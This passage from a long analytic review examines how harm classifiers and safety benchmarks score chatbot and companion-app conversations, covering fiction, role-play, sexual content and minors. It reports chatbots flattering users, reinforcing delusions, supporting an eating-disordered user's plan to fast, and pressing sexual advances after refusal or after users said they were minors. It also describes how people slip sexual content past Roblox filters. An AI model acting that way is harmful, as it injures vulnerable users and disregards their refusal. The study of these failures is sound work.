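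Morrin and colleagues' other argument, which is harder to answer, is that even a perfect reading of the transcript wouldn't be enough. Two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and a psychiatrist's highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say the least. They therefore propose asking users after a conversation about their certainty and their urge to continue, tracking their sleep and behaviour, and linking donated transcripts to health records.

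**Logs from delusional spirals.** Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations, including ones of the length that short tests miss. The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Many of these people came from a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. The team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Two people account for 48% of all the messages, so a rate calculated over the whole collection depends heavily on those two.

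After reading the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or implying that the chatbot was sentient. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored each message from 0 to 10 on how strongly it fitted a code. The cut-off was 7 for most codes and 9 for some others, including those about self-harm and violence.

To check the labels, three members of the team judged each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.613 among the humans and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The model agreed with the human majority almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, but neither figure is high.

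The model's false-positive rate on the 560 messages was 31.4%, but that figure is inflated because the team drew half of the sample from messages the model had flagged. On the randomly chosen half, the rate was 11.8%. The model flagged 49 of those 280 messages, and people confirmed only 19 of the flags. People marked 25 of the 280 as positive, so the model flagged about twice as many messages as they did.

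Reliability also varied a lot between codes. People confirmed 13 of 14 flags for chatbots implying sentience, but only 4 of 13 for chatbots attributing grand significance to the user or the chat. The finding that 21.2% of chatbot messages implied sentience is therefore much more reliable than the finding that 37.5% attributed grand significance. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every flagged message and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Reading only the flagged messages corrects false positives but can't find relevant messages that the model failed to flag.

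At most 151 of the 391,562 messages, or about one in 2,600, were confirmed as suicidal or violent. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the team's codes. A classifier with categories only for violence, self-harm and similar content would give a very incomplete account of these logs. But the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, and chatbots may flatter them just as much. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

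Akpinar and colleagues partly address this problem by detecting behaviours that could contribute to slow harm and following them over time. The eight behaviours include presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships and promising to agree with the user unconditionally. On held-out replies labelled by one person, their best system had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%. They don't treat any single detection as evidence of harm, since one affectionate reply may be harmless even if a long series of them isn't. Deciding how long a series is too long would still require evidence about what happened to users.

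### Judging whole companion dialogues

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on dialogues in which a companion might gradually start behaving harmfully. They created 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting has an invented user, a matching companion character and a situation. The harms include self-harm, hate speech and relationship harms such as manipulation, control and infidelity. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and kept pushing towards the harmful behaviour. Ten models each played the companion, in separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven exchanges.

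Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each dialogue as a whole, calling it unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed the target behaviour. On 390 dialogues that people also labelled, its kappa with the human labels was 0.95. Averaged over the ten models, the share of dialogues judged unsafe was 9.8% at one turn, 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

One unsafe reply makes the whole dialogue unsafe, so the share of unsafe dialogues would rise with length even if later replies were no worse than the first. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe. The observed share was 28%, so the failures are probably concentrated in certain models and settings. The share also depends on which model plays the user. In a smaller test with three companion models, it was 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini,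 so none of these figures estimates how often real companion chats become unsafe.

The judge also had to quote the offending replies, which shows the turn at which each dialogue first went wrong. Among unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16% first went wrong at turn 1 and 44% only after turn 3. The actual first failures may have come earlier. If first replies were unsafe as often in the long dialogues as in the one-turn ones, about 35% of the unsafe long dialogues should have gone wrong at turn 1. Perhaps the judge, even when it was right that a dialogue was unsafe, tended to quote the most blatant reply and pass over a milder one at the start.

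Liao and colleagues also tested guard models on 857 dialogues cut off after a particular reply, 528 of them unsafe and 329 safe. They trained a guard model of their own, CompanionGuard, on other dialogues from the same source. The accuracy and F1 scores they report imply these rates:

| Model | Unsafe dialogues flagged | Safe dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 36% | 22% |
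| gpt-oss-safeguard with the study's own policy | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a general-purpose model) | 94% | 73% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |

The general guard models missed more than half of the unsafe dialogues. All of them were less accurate than a filter that flagged everything, which would have been right 62% of the time on this test. Giving Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard the study's list of harms didn't help. Even with the list, neither correctly identified any case of disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity.

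CompanionGuard's false-positive rate depended on how its training dialogues were cut and labeled. In one version, the team trained it on whole dialogues with one label each, so an unsafe example could include many harmless replies. That version flagged 45.9% of the safe dialogues. In the final version, each unsafe example ended at the first bad reply, and the same dialogue without that reply served as a safe example. This reduced the false-positive rate to 27.05%, but the share of unsafe dialogues caught also fell, from about 80% to 74%.

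A false-positive rate of 27% would be far too high for most apps, but many of the safe examples in this test are unusually difficult because they stop just before a companion misbehaves. On CompanionHarm, a separate set of 1,391 real companion conversations, the reported scores imply that CompanionGuard flagged about 8% of the safe conversations. It caught only 32% of the harmful ones.

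## Fiction and role-play

OpenAI's guide for developers shows the moderation endpoint's output for a single frame of a war film. The endpoint flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. All the other scores are below 0.01. OpenAI's definition of violence has no exception for fiction, so the flag isn't a mistake just because anyone fighting in the frame is presumably an actor.

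### Depiction and conduct

Some flags are wrong by the classifier's own definition. OpenAI's endpoint flagged a complaint about a time clock as violent, although the message depicted no violence. Better training or a higher cut-off might have prevented that error. The flag on the war film is correct, but counting the film as a violent act would be a mistake. Improving the classifier cannot prevent this mistake, because a perfect classifier would score the frame even higher.

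Accuracy tests don't reveal this second mistake. If annotators label messages by whether they depict violence, a classifier that flags every sword fight can have a precision of 100%, even if none of the fights harmed anyone. Anyone who calls a flag on fiction a false positive therefore has to specify whether the standard is depicted violence or actual harm.

OpenAI's definitions also differ in how much a fictional setting matters:

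| Category | What the definition requires | Does it matter that the text is fiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Content that depicts violence | No |
| Self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No, because depiction is enough |
| Self-harm/intent | The speaker is self-harming or means to | It depends on who counts as the speaker |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | No, if the instructions would work |
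| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | It depends on whether a character counts as a target |

Suppose a student pastes in Juliet's last speech, in which she takes Romeo's dagger and means to die. OpenAI's definition of self-harm/intent leaves unclear whether the speaker is Juliet or the student. A flag would be wrong if the speaker is the student. If the speaker is Juliet, the flag would be correct, but it would give no reason to worry about the student.

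### What a fictional setting changes

In most stories, the words belong to a character, so a novelist who writes a murderer's confession hasn't confessed to anything. But people also use characters to talk about themselves. If the person who had given away their books and finished the letters had a ship's doctor say the same words in a sea adventure, the plan might still be the person's own.

The chatbot's lines belong to a character too, but a real person reads them. If a chatbot playing a cult leader orders the user's character to stop eating, and the user has an eating disorder, the order may affect her even though she knows it is part of a game.

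A threat in a story usually has no real target either. The guard in the dagger scene doesn't exist, so there is nobody to warn. The case is harder when someone uses a story to rehearse a real plan. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a thriller in which the hero waits behind an accountant's office on a Thursday because she leaves by the back door at ten past six. The man's former wife is an accountant who leaves work by the back door at that time. The same scene could appear in a published thriller, and a classifier given only the text would score both the same.

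A real person in a story is a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish a plan. Writers often borrow from life, and plenty of people have written a revenge story about a boss they would never touch. A story with no real target can still be dangerous if it contains usable instructions, because a method for making a poison works just as well when a fictional chemist dictates it.

Whether the user agreed to the insults also matters. A user who writes, "I'm the prisoner, you're the interrogator, don't go easy on me", has asked for the insults that follow. Forty messages later she writes, "ok stop, this is actually upsetting me", but the chatbot treats her words as the prisoner's and carries on. The insults before and after that message could have identical scores, though she agreed only to the earlier ones. To judge the later ones, someone has to read the conversation and find where her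 agreement ended, because the score for a single insult doesn't include that information.

### The television-script audit

The best-known test of a harm classifier on fiction grew out of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write television scripts, but content warnings kept interrupting their work, so they studied the warnings instead in *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024).

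The researchers collected up to three plot summaries for each of the 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular American shows. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from every summary and GPT-4 wrote one. The researchers also found real scripts for 81 of the shows. They ran all the summaries and scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, repeating each test because the endpoint sometimes gave the same text different scores.

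| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Much of the gap between real and generated scripts is probably due to length. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times the 576-word average that the team's chosen prompt produced in a trial. If every stretch of 576 words had an independent 18.6% chance of a flag, about 98% of real scripts would contain at least one. The calculation is crude, because violent scenes cluster in violent shows, but it suggests that length alone could explain the whole gap.

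The unequal number of runs may also have widened the gap. The team ran each real script 60 times and each generated one 20 times. In a consistency check, they counted a script as flagged if any run flagged it. If they used the same rule for the main results, each real script had three times as many chances to be flagged.

The language models may also have toned down the stories. The endpoint flagged prompts containing the longest, scene-by-scene summaries more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them.

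**Genre and age rating.** Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag. The endpoint flagged more than 45% of the generated scripts for each of *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. In a regression on the GPT-3.5 scripts that included genre and age rating, science fiction raised the chance of a flag by 23 percentage points, horror by 22, crime by 17 and fantasy by 12. A higher age rating added only about 4 points. Animation added 25, mostly through flags for harassment, but that estimate comes from a few shows, including *South Park*.

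The endpoint flagged 50% of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which may be unsuitable for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. These percentages are rough because the 81 scripts are divided among several ratings. But genre has a large enough effect to matter for companion chat. If one app attracts fantasy players and another attracts people who want to talk about their day, the apps' violence flags may differ only because people use them for different things.

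From 269,578 results, the team also estimated the endpoint's hidden cut-offs by finding the highest score in each category that didn't produce a flag and the lowest that did. The cut-off was about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.42 for harassment, 0.38 for self-harm and 0.01 for self-harm instructions. A researcher who applied 0.5 to the same raw scores would have flagged more scripts for violence than OpenAI did, and fewer for self-harm.

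Mahomed and colleagues call the results over-moderation. Whether they are right depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. If it means that a script depicts violence, the flag on *Daredevil* is correct. But OpenAI's documentation at the time described the score as confidence that the text violated its policy, and ChatGPT warned users that such content might break the rules. OpenAI allowed users as young as 13, so it is hard to see why a script that broadcasters considered suitable for 14-year-olds should break those rules. Danaë Metaxa, one of the audit's senior authors, argues in Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) that people need to be able to discuss subjects such as self-harm with care, and that companies have little interest in making the enormous effort this would take.

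The audit is now mainly of historical interest. It tested text-moderation-006, which OpenAI replaced within weeks. The team's first tests of the replacement indicated major changes, and they could no longer run the old version. The 69% figure therefore doesn't estimate how the current endpoint treats television scripts.

### Later tests on stories

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) compared five moderation services on a much larger collection of film and television plot summaries, not scripts. The services were OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google's text moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The team labelled the summaries by age rating, assuming that a summary should not be blocked if the film was rated PG-13 or lower or the television episode TV-14 or lower.

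Using film ratings to label summaries is a clever way to get thousands of labels without paying annotators, but the labels can identify only false positives. They can't show which texts a service should have flagged, because a summary of an adult film may be mild. Even the false positives are false only by the standard of what teenagers may watch. A summary of a battle in a PG-13 film still depicts violence.

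The false-positive rates below compare short online comments with longer texts, which consisted of the plot summaries and a test dataset from OpenAI:

| Service | Short online comments | Longer texts, including plots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% | 3% |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 6% |
| Claude with a prompt | 60% | 8% |

All three did much better on the longer texts, perhaps because summaries on Wikipedia and film sites are seldom explicit. OpenAI's 3% doesn't show that its endpoint had improved since the television-script audit, because a summary might mention in one clause a shooting that takes up several pages of script. Within the same kind of material, every service except Llama Guard was more likely to wrongly flag longer texts.

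The team then read, for each service, 50 of the acceptable texts that it had wrongly flagged or given its highest scores. Violence was the most common theme for four of the five services, appearing in 29 of OpenAI's 50 texts and 32 of Claude's. For Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 fitted none of the team's categories, and many looked harmless.

Error rates also varied by subject. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable longer texts related to men, compared with 8% overall. The team identified many of these films from Wikipedia categories such as films about kings, princes and brothers, so some of the excess may come from battles and feuds. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to identity alone. They also found that texts about disability were more likely to get flags or high scores for self-harm. If this happens in companion chat, a story about a disabled character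 could get more self-harm flags than the same story about a character without a disability. This systematic error would distort any comparison between kinds of story.

A more recent check of OpenAI's endpoint, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), found that violence accounted for 81.5% of the content the endpoint flagged in texts about social issues. The flagged content included a good deal of educational, historical and news material. The problem therefore isn't confined to fiction, since factual writing, such as a textbook account of a massacre, can also depict violence without being an act of violence.

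*Rushes* (2026), a dataset of interactive action and adventure stories, shows how much a severity scale can help. Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft service, rated 1,256 of 3,982 machine-written passages (31.5%) above zero for violence. Of those, 1,142 were at the lowest level above zero, which the paper attributes to ordinary features of the genre such as science-fiction combat. Raising the cut-off by one level would have reduced the flag rate to 2.9%. Raising a cut-off on OpenAI's scores might not have the same effect, because they measure confidence, not severity.

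### How much of chat is fiction

How much this matters depends on how often people use chatbots for stories. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They first excluded conversations that a word list marked as probably not fiction. They then used a language model, o4-mini, to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation. They defined fiction broadly, including role-play, fan fiction, erotica and "what if" questions. On 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves, the model had 97% precision and 94% recall.

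They found that 34% of the conversations asked for fiction. WildChat also marks a conversation as toxic if either Detoxify or OpenAI's older moderation model flagged any message in it. The published totals show how far the two groups overlap (the figures for other conversations come from subtraction):

| | Conversations | Marked toxic | Share marked toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 67,744 | 35% |
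| Other | 378,182 | 27,126 | 7% |
| All | 573,453 | 94,870 | 17% |

One in six ChatGPT conversations is marked toxic, but 71% of those are fiction. A fiction conversation is almost five times as likely as any other to be marked toxic.

The overlap doesn't show that the flags are wrong. Some of these stories may be hateful or cruel by anyone's standard, and about a quarter of the fiction is sexually explicit, which is a separate issue. Part of the difference could also arise if the stories were longer than other chats.

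Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. If 35% of the fiction and 7% of the rest were still marked toxic in this smaller sample, the overall toxic share would fall from 17% of conversations to about 9%, which is closer to a share of users.

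Some users ask for the same story repeatedly. One had more than 30 similar conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage while her companion solves an old murder. If a classifier flagged the murder each time, this one user would add more than 30 conversations to the number counted as toxic.

WildChat isn't a representative sample of ChatGPT users. The service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits. Companion apps could well have an even larger share of fiction, since many are built around characters.

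### Companion apps and their characters

The choice of character can change the results of a safety test. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a language model played nine invented users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress, and a member of the misogynistic incel community. Each user first had 40 exchanges of small talk with the AI companion Replika, then went through scenarios designed to bring up risky subjects. GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful.

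The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI, where users choose from a large catalogue of characters. Some have names such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", and the researchers warn that choosing them could inflate the harm rate. They used two popular characters without such traits instead, one boyfriend and one girlfriend. GPT-5 judged 35.7% of the 1,586 replies harmful.

The warning applies to any count of flags on such an app. Someone who chooses Alice the Bully has asked for insults, and a classifier that flags those insults is working correctly. If bully characters became more popular, the app's flag rate would rise even if every character behaved as before. But because the 35.7% excludes these characters, it doesn't measure what happens to users who choose them, some of whom may be hurt by what they asked for. Two characters are also too few to establish that Character.AI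 is generally less safe than Replika.

In both apps, the harmful replies were mostly sympathetic. When an invented user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika replied, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." A content classifier would probably give that reply a very low score and a pirate's threat to throw someone overboard a high one.

The harm rates come from deliberately risky scenarios, so they don't describe ordinary use. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, but if the human labelers found harm about as often as GPT-5 did, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The invented users also had to speak directly, without narration or stage directions, so the test is weak evidence about role-play in which users narrate what their characters do.

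### Real intent inside a story

Exempting fiction would discard 71% of the WildChat conversations marked toxic without anyone reading them, including any that used a story to express real distress or obtain real instructions. People could also avoid detection by adding "in my novel" to a request. Even without an exemption, classifiers can miss unsafe content in fiction. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for testing guard models, describes one that labelled an unsafe prompt and an unsafe reply as safe, apparently because the creative writing disguised the content.

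A narrower written rule would be better, one that could allow depictions of violence but still count usable instructions, threats against real people and distress that the user expresses outside the story. Detailed rules seem to help. When *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* replaced bare category names with detailed rules, every model flagged fewer randomly chosen social media posts. But even a well-written rule about real targets helps little if the classifier cannot tell whether a target is real.

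That information often lies outside the message. While checking apparent misses by its own classifier, *GLiGuard* (2026) found fragments such as "Yes, that is the one" that annotators had labelled unsafe because of the conversation around them. For a violent story, several kinds of evidence might help:

- **The start of the scene.** An invitation to play, or a long plot before the violence, makes a game more likely. It doesn't exclude a real plan that someone has put into a game.
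- **Details from the user's life.** A victim with the name, workplace and routine of someone the user knows is more worrying than an invented guard.
- **Requests that the plot doesn't need.** A reader of a thriller rarely needs an exact dose or a tested method. Some novelists do like to get such details right.
- **Remarks outside the story.** A user may drop the character's voice to say that the scene is upsetting, or that part of it is true.
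- **Other conversations and events.** The user may have asked the same question the day before without any story, or bought the equipment that the character uses.

Evidence helps separate a game from a plan only if it is more common in one than in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one violent role-play in 1,000 rehearses a real plan. If games and rehearsals get similar violence scores, a high score leaves the chance of a rehearsal at 1 in 1,000. Now suppose 50% of rehearsals name someone the user really knows, compared with 2% of games. Finding such a name multiplies the odds of a rehearsal by 50/2, or 25, raising the chance to about 2.4%. Suppose also that 40% of rehearsals give that person's actual workplace and hours, compared with 0.5% of games. Finding those details multiplies the odds by another 80, raising the chance to about 67%.

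This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent among games and among rehearsals. They probably aren't, because a writer who bases a character on a colleague is likely to use the office as the setting too. The second clue would then add less evidence than calculated, and the true chance could be well below 67%.

The chatbot can also step out of character and ask whether the user is all right, or whether any of the story is real. The user may lie or not answer, and a player who only wanted an adventure may find the interruption annoying. But someone who has been using a fictional ship's doctor to talk about their own plans might say so when asked.

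## Sexual content

OpenAI defines sexual content mainly by whether the text is meant to arouse, not by whether everyone in the conversation wanted it. A score, high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether anyone was harassed.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's classifier. Annotators sorted sexual text into medical or educational material, legal erotica, depictions of acts that could be illegal in real life (presumably including rape), and content involving minors. But the model returned only two sexual scores, one for all undesired sexual content and one for content involving minors. A rape scene and a love scene between a married couple therefore fell into the same category. Today's endpoint still has only those two sexual categories.

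### Arousal, consent and age

Here are four invented messages from a companion app:

1. The user has set up a romance between two adult characters, and the chatbot describes them undressing each other.
2. The user has said that she only wants a friend. The chatbot replies, "You say that, but I can tell you want a kiss."
3. The user asks about contraception, and the chatbot explains that oil-based lubricants can damage latex condoms.
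4. In the middle of a romantic role-play, the user writes, "Got to go, Mum takes my phone at nine on school nights."

| Message | Meant to arouse? | Unwanted? | Sign of a minor? | Sexual score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love scene | Yes | No | No | 0.93 |
| Kiss | Slightly | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Condoms | No | No | No | 0.07 |
| Phone | No | Unknown | Yes | 0.01 |

A cut-off of 0.5 flags only the love scene, which needs no action if the app allows erotica. It misses the unwanted advance because its wording is mild. It also misses the message about the phone, which contains nothing sexual and is worrying only because of the role-play around it.

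A severity scale would not fix this. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades content by level of risk, puts educational resources about sexual wellness at the lowest level and detailed descriptions of hard-core sex at the highest. This scale would separate the condom advice from a very explicit love scene, but it would still rank the unwanted kiss below the scene the user had asked for.

The user's age can also differ from the character's. When a 15-year-old plays a 30-year-old, the text may contain no sign of a minor. An adult can also play a schoolchild, and OpenAI's definition of sexual/minors has no exception for fictional characters.

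### A definition that includes refusal

*AICompanionBench* counts a conversation as "sexual behavior" if the chatbot makes advances and the user expresses dislike, refuses or asks it to stop. A conversation also counts if the user or the chatbot's character is underage, or if the chatbot encourages practices such as incest.

But under their instructions, the judges also count sexual conversations that the user enjoys. The category therefore covers both harassment and love scenes, so we can't tell from the count how many advances were unwanted.

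The researchers collected 43,851 snippets of conversation from screenshots that people had posted to a Reddit forum about Replika, and screened them with six language models. They kept the snippets that four of the six models flagged as unsafe, plus a sample of those that at least five flagged. After they removed unusable snippets, 2,123 remained. One person then labelled each snippet.

These labels agreed only moderately with the most common answer from 20 language models (a kappa of 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers. Because the final test evaluated the same 20 models, the revision may have made them look more accurate than they are.

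About 48% of the snippets were sexual and 465 (22%) were harmless. Neither figure reflects ordinary use of Replika, because people chose which screenshots to post and the models then filtered them.

The models' accuracy across all the categories ranged from 26% to 86%. Sexual behaviour was among the easiest categories. Nineteen of the 20 models had a precision of at least 80% on it, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 98%. Nearly half of the snippets are sexual, which makes high precision easier to reach. The paper doesn't give recall for each category, so readers can't tell how many unwanted advances the models missed. A model could also score well by recognising explicit text without detecting refusals, because the category includes conversations that users enjoyed.

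Of the 465 harmless snippets, a small Qwen model wrongly flagged 3%, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. Some models mistook a role-play about a human sacrifice for physical aggression.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the selection method. If at least four of the six screening models flagged each snippet as unsafe, their false-positive rates should add up to at least 4, but the published rates add up to 2.68. Perhaps the screening used each model's safe-or-unsafe label and the test used its category label, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

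The paper also reports that 16 of the 20 models had a precision below 80% for "no harm". This means that people had labelled more than a fifth of the snippets each of these models called harmless as harmful. The low precision is therefore a sign that the models miss harm, although the paper treats it as a sign that they flag too much. Mistral Medium 3 had perfect precision for "no harm" because it almost never gave that answer.

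### Persistence after refusal

Many complaints about Replika concern what the chatbot did after a user said no. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 Google Play reviews of the app from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240 of those, leaving 800.

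Of the 800 reviews, 177 described persistent sexual behaviour by the chatbot, often after the user had objected. Another 317 gave too little detail to classify. Excluding those, about 37% described persistence. In 85 reviews, users said that safety measures had failed and that the chatbot carried on after they had voted down its messages, told it to stop or chosen a non-romantic relationship setting. One user had picked the "brother" setting to prevent flirting.

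Scoring only the chatbot's messages would miss the harm when a chatbot continues a sexual scene after the user refuses. Suppose a chatbot strokes the user's hair (0.24), the user says she just wants to talk, and the chatbot kisses her neck (0.38). She writes "No. Stop." (0.01), and the chatbot tells her she is cute when she's cross and pulls her onto the bed (0.46). No message reaches the 0.5 cut-off. If she had written "go on" each time, a classifier that receives one message at a time would have given the chatbot's messages the same scores. Counting her messages too wouldn't help, because a refusal isn't sexual content.

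A better method is to find each refusal and then check whether the sexual content continues, using a lower cut-off from that point on. A cut-off of 0.2 after the first refusal would flag both the kiss and the final message. Finding refusals takes some judgement, though, because a character may say no in a scene the user is enjoying, and an uncomfortable user may just change the subject.

The reviews can't show how common the problem is. The 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews in the study and 0.5% of all the reviews collected, but neither figure is a share of users or conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that public complaints probably over-represent bad experiences. But many people who were harassed may have deleted the app without writing a review, and the filters removed the longest reviews, which may have been the most detailed. A single review can also describe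 one message or months of them.

Complaints peaked at just under 3% of a month's reviews around December 2022, when Replika's male avatars became able to send erotic selfies. Their share fell substantially after the developers restricted sexual features in early 2023. This timing is some evidence that the features contributed to the complaints, although press coverage of the chatbot's behaviour grew at about the same time.

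### Disguised words and imagined content

People can also hide sexual content from a filter. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues recorded about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox had already replaced blocked text with hash signs, so anything still readable had passed its filter.

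The sexual content that remained often used euphemisms, partial words or innuendo that made sense only in context. One user misspelled an explicit word, had a message masked, and then got a phonetic spelling through. Others split blocked words across several messages, so that a filter checking one message at a time would receive only fragments.

The researchers can't calculate a miss rate because nobody labelled all two million messages. To find unsafe conversations, they ran a language model on blocks of 50 messages. In a test on 2,000 labelled blocks, it found 71% of the unsafe ones, so it probably missed many others. Giving the model more context made it possible to find disguised content, but many of its flags were wrong. The researchers read 80 conversations it had flagged as sexual and rejected 41 of them.

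These were conversations between people, and the filter was Roblox's own. Users of a companion app that allows erotica have less reason to disguise their words, so the endpoint might miss less sexual content there than on an app that blocks erotica.

Language models may also bring up sexual content that isn't there. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books, using 17 prompts for each. Half were "restricted", meaning someone had formally asked an American school or library to remove them or limit access. The researchers used records of those requests, and their own check of a fifth of the books, to estimate how many contained sexual content.

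| Books | Contain sexual content (estimate) | Answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | about 65% | 87.5% |
| Unrestricted | about 5% | 44.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate a real association between restricted books and sex. But the excess is about 23 percentage points for restricted books and 40 for other books. A general tendency to mention sex fits these figures better than a stereotype about restricted books does.

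Some of the excess may come from the method. The researchers counted mentions by keyword, so a statement that a novel has no explicit scenes could have counted as a mention. Some prompts also encouraged such mentions, including a request for the "most controversial or explicit scenes" in every book.

The models were given only a title and an author, not the text itself, so the results may not carry over to chat logs. Still, anyone who uses a language model to label long conversations as sexual should have it quote the relevant passage, so a person can check that the passage exists.

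### Minors

Sexual content involving minors needs its own cut-off because missed messages and wrong flags can both do great harm. A miss can leave a child in a sexual conversation or in contact with an abuser, while a wrong flag can get an innocent adult banned or reported to the police for a serious crime.

The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the losses from the two mistakes, so making both mistakes worse doesn't necessarily move it. It does make human review worthwhile over a much wider range of scores. In the earlier example with two cut-offs, reviewers saw cases with a probability of harm between 0.05 and 0.8. If a review still counts as a loss of 1 unit, but a wrong accusation counts as 100 and a miss as 1,000, the range becomes 0.001 to 0.99. Almost every case with a real chance of involving a minor should then go to a person before anyone takes serious action.

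The reviewer needs the whole conversation because the evidence of age and the sexual content are often in different messages. In one Roblox conversation, a user asked what grade another user was in, was told sixth, and then asked for a phone number. Some users who reviewed Replika said that the chatbot had continued sexual role-play after they told it they were minors. A classifier that received only the chatbot's next message would have no evidence of the user's age. An app therefore needs to do more than set a separate cut-off for sexual/minors, and should also look for signs of age anywhere in a conversation that contains sexual content. Pictures need a separate check because OpenAI's sexual/minors category covers only text.

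Even the full conversation may not settle the user's age. Children lie about being adults, and a user who mentions homework every day may be a teacher or parent. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that restricts romantic and sexual chats, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version applies to every user whom OpenAI can detect is under 18. Detecting age is also a classification problem, and errors can place adults under the tighter restrictions or leave teenagers without them.

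### What providers allow adults

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the plan against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). OpenAI then delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the adult mode had no launch date (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

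Other providers are more permissive. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with xAI's chatbot Grok, which has looser limits and a "Spicy" mode.

Messages with the same score can therefore break the rules on one service and be allowed on another. The love scene that scored 0.93 would probably break ChatGPT's rules, but it would be an ordinary use of a companion app that sells erotic role-play to adults. If the user turned out to be 15, the scene would be a serious failure on either service, but its score would still be 0.93.

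A single service can also change its rules. A scene that Replika offered as a feature in 2022 might have broken the service's rules after the restrictions of early 2023. To count breaches in a collection of chats, a researcher needs to know which service each chat came from and which rules applied when it took place.

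## When flags rise with time or length

Suppose a companion app's classifier flags 4% of the messages in the first half of conversations and 7% in the second half. This increase doesn't by itself show that the conversations become more harmful as they go on. The same caution applies when the flag rate is higher in long conversations than in short ones, or in June than in January.

The conclusion follows only if the classifier's mistakes are equally common in both halves and the classifier, the users and the rules stay nearly the same. Any of these conditions can fail.

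### Other reasons for a rise

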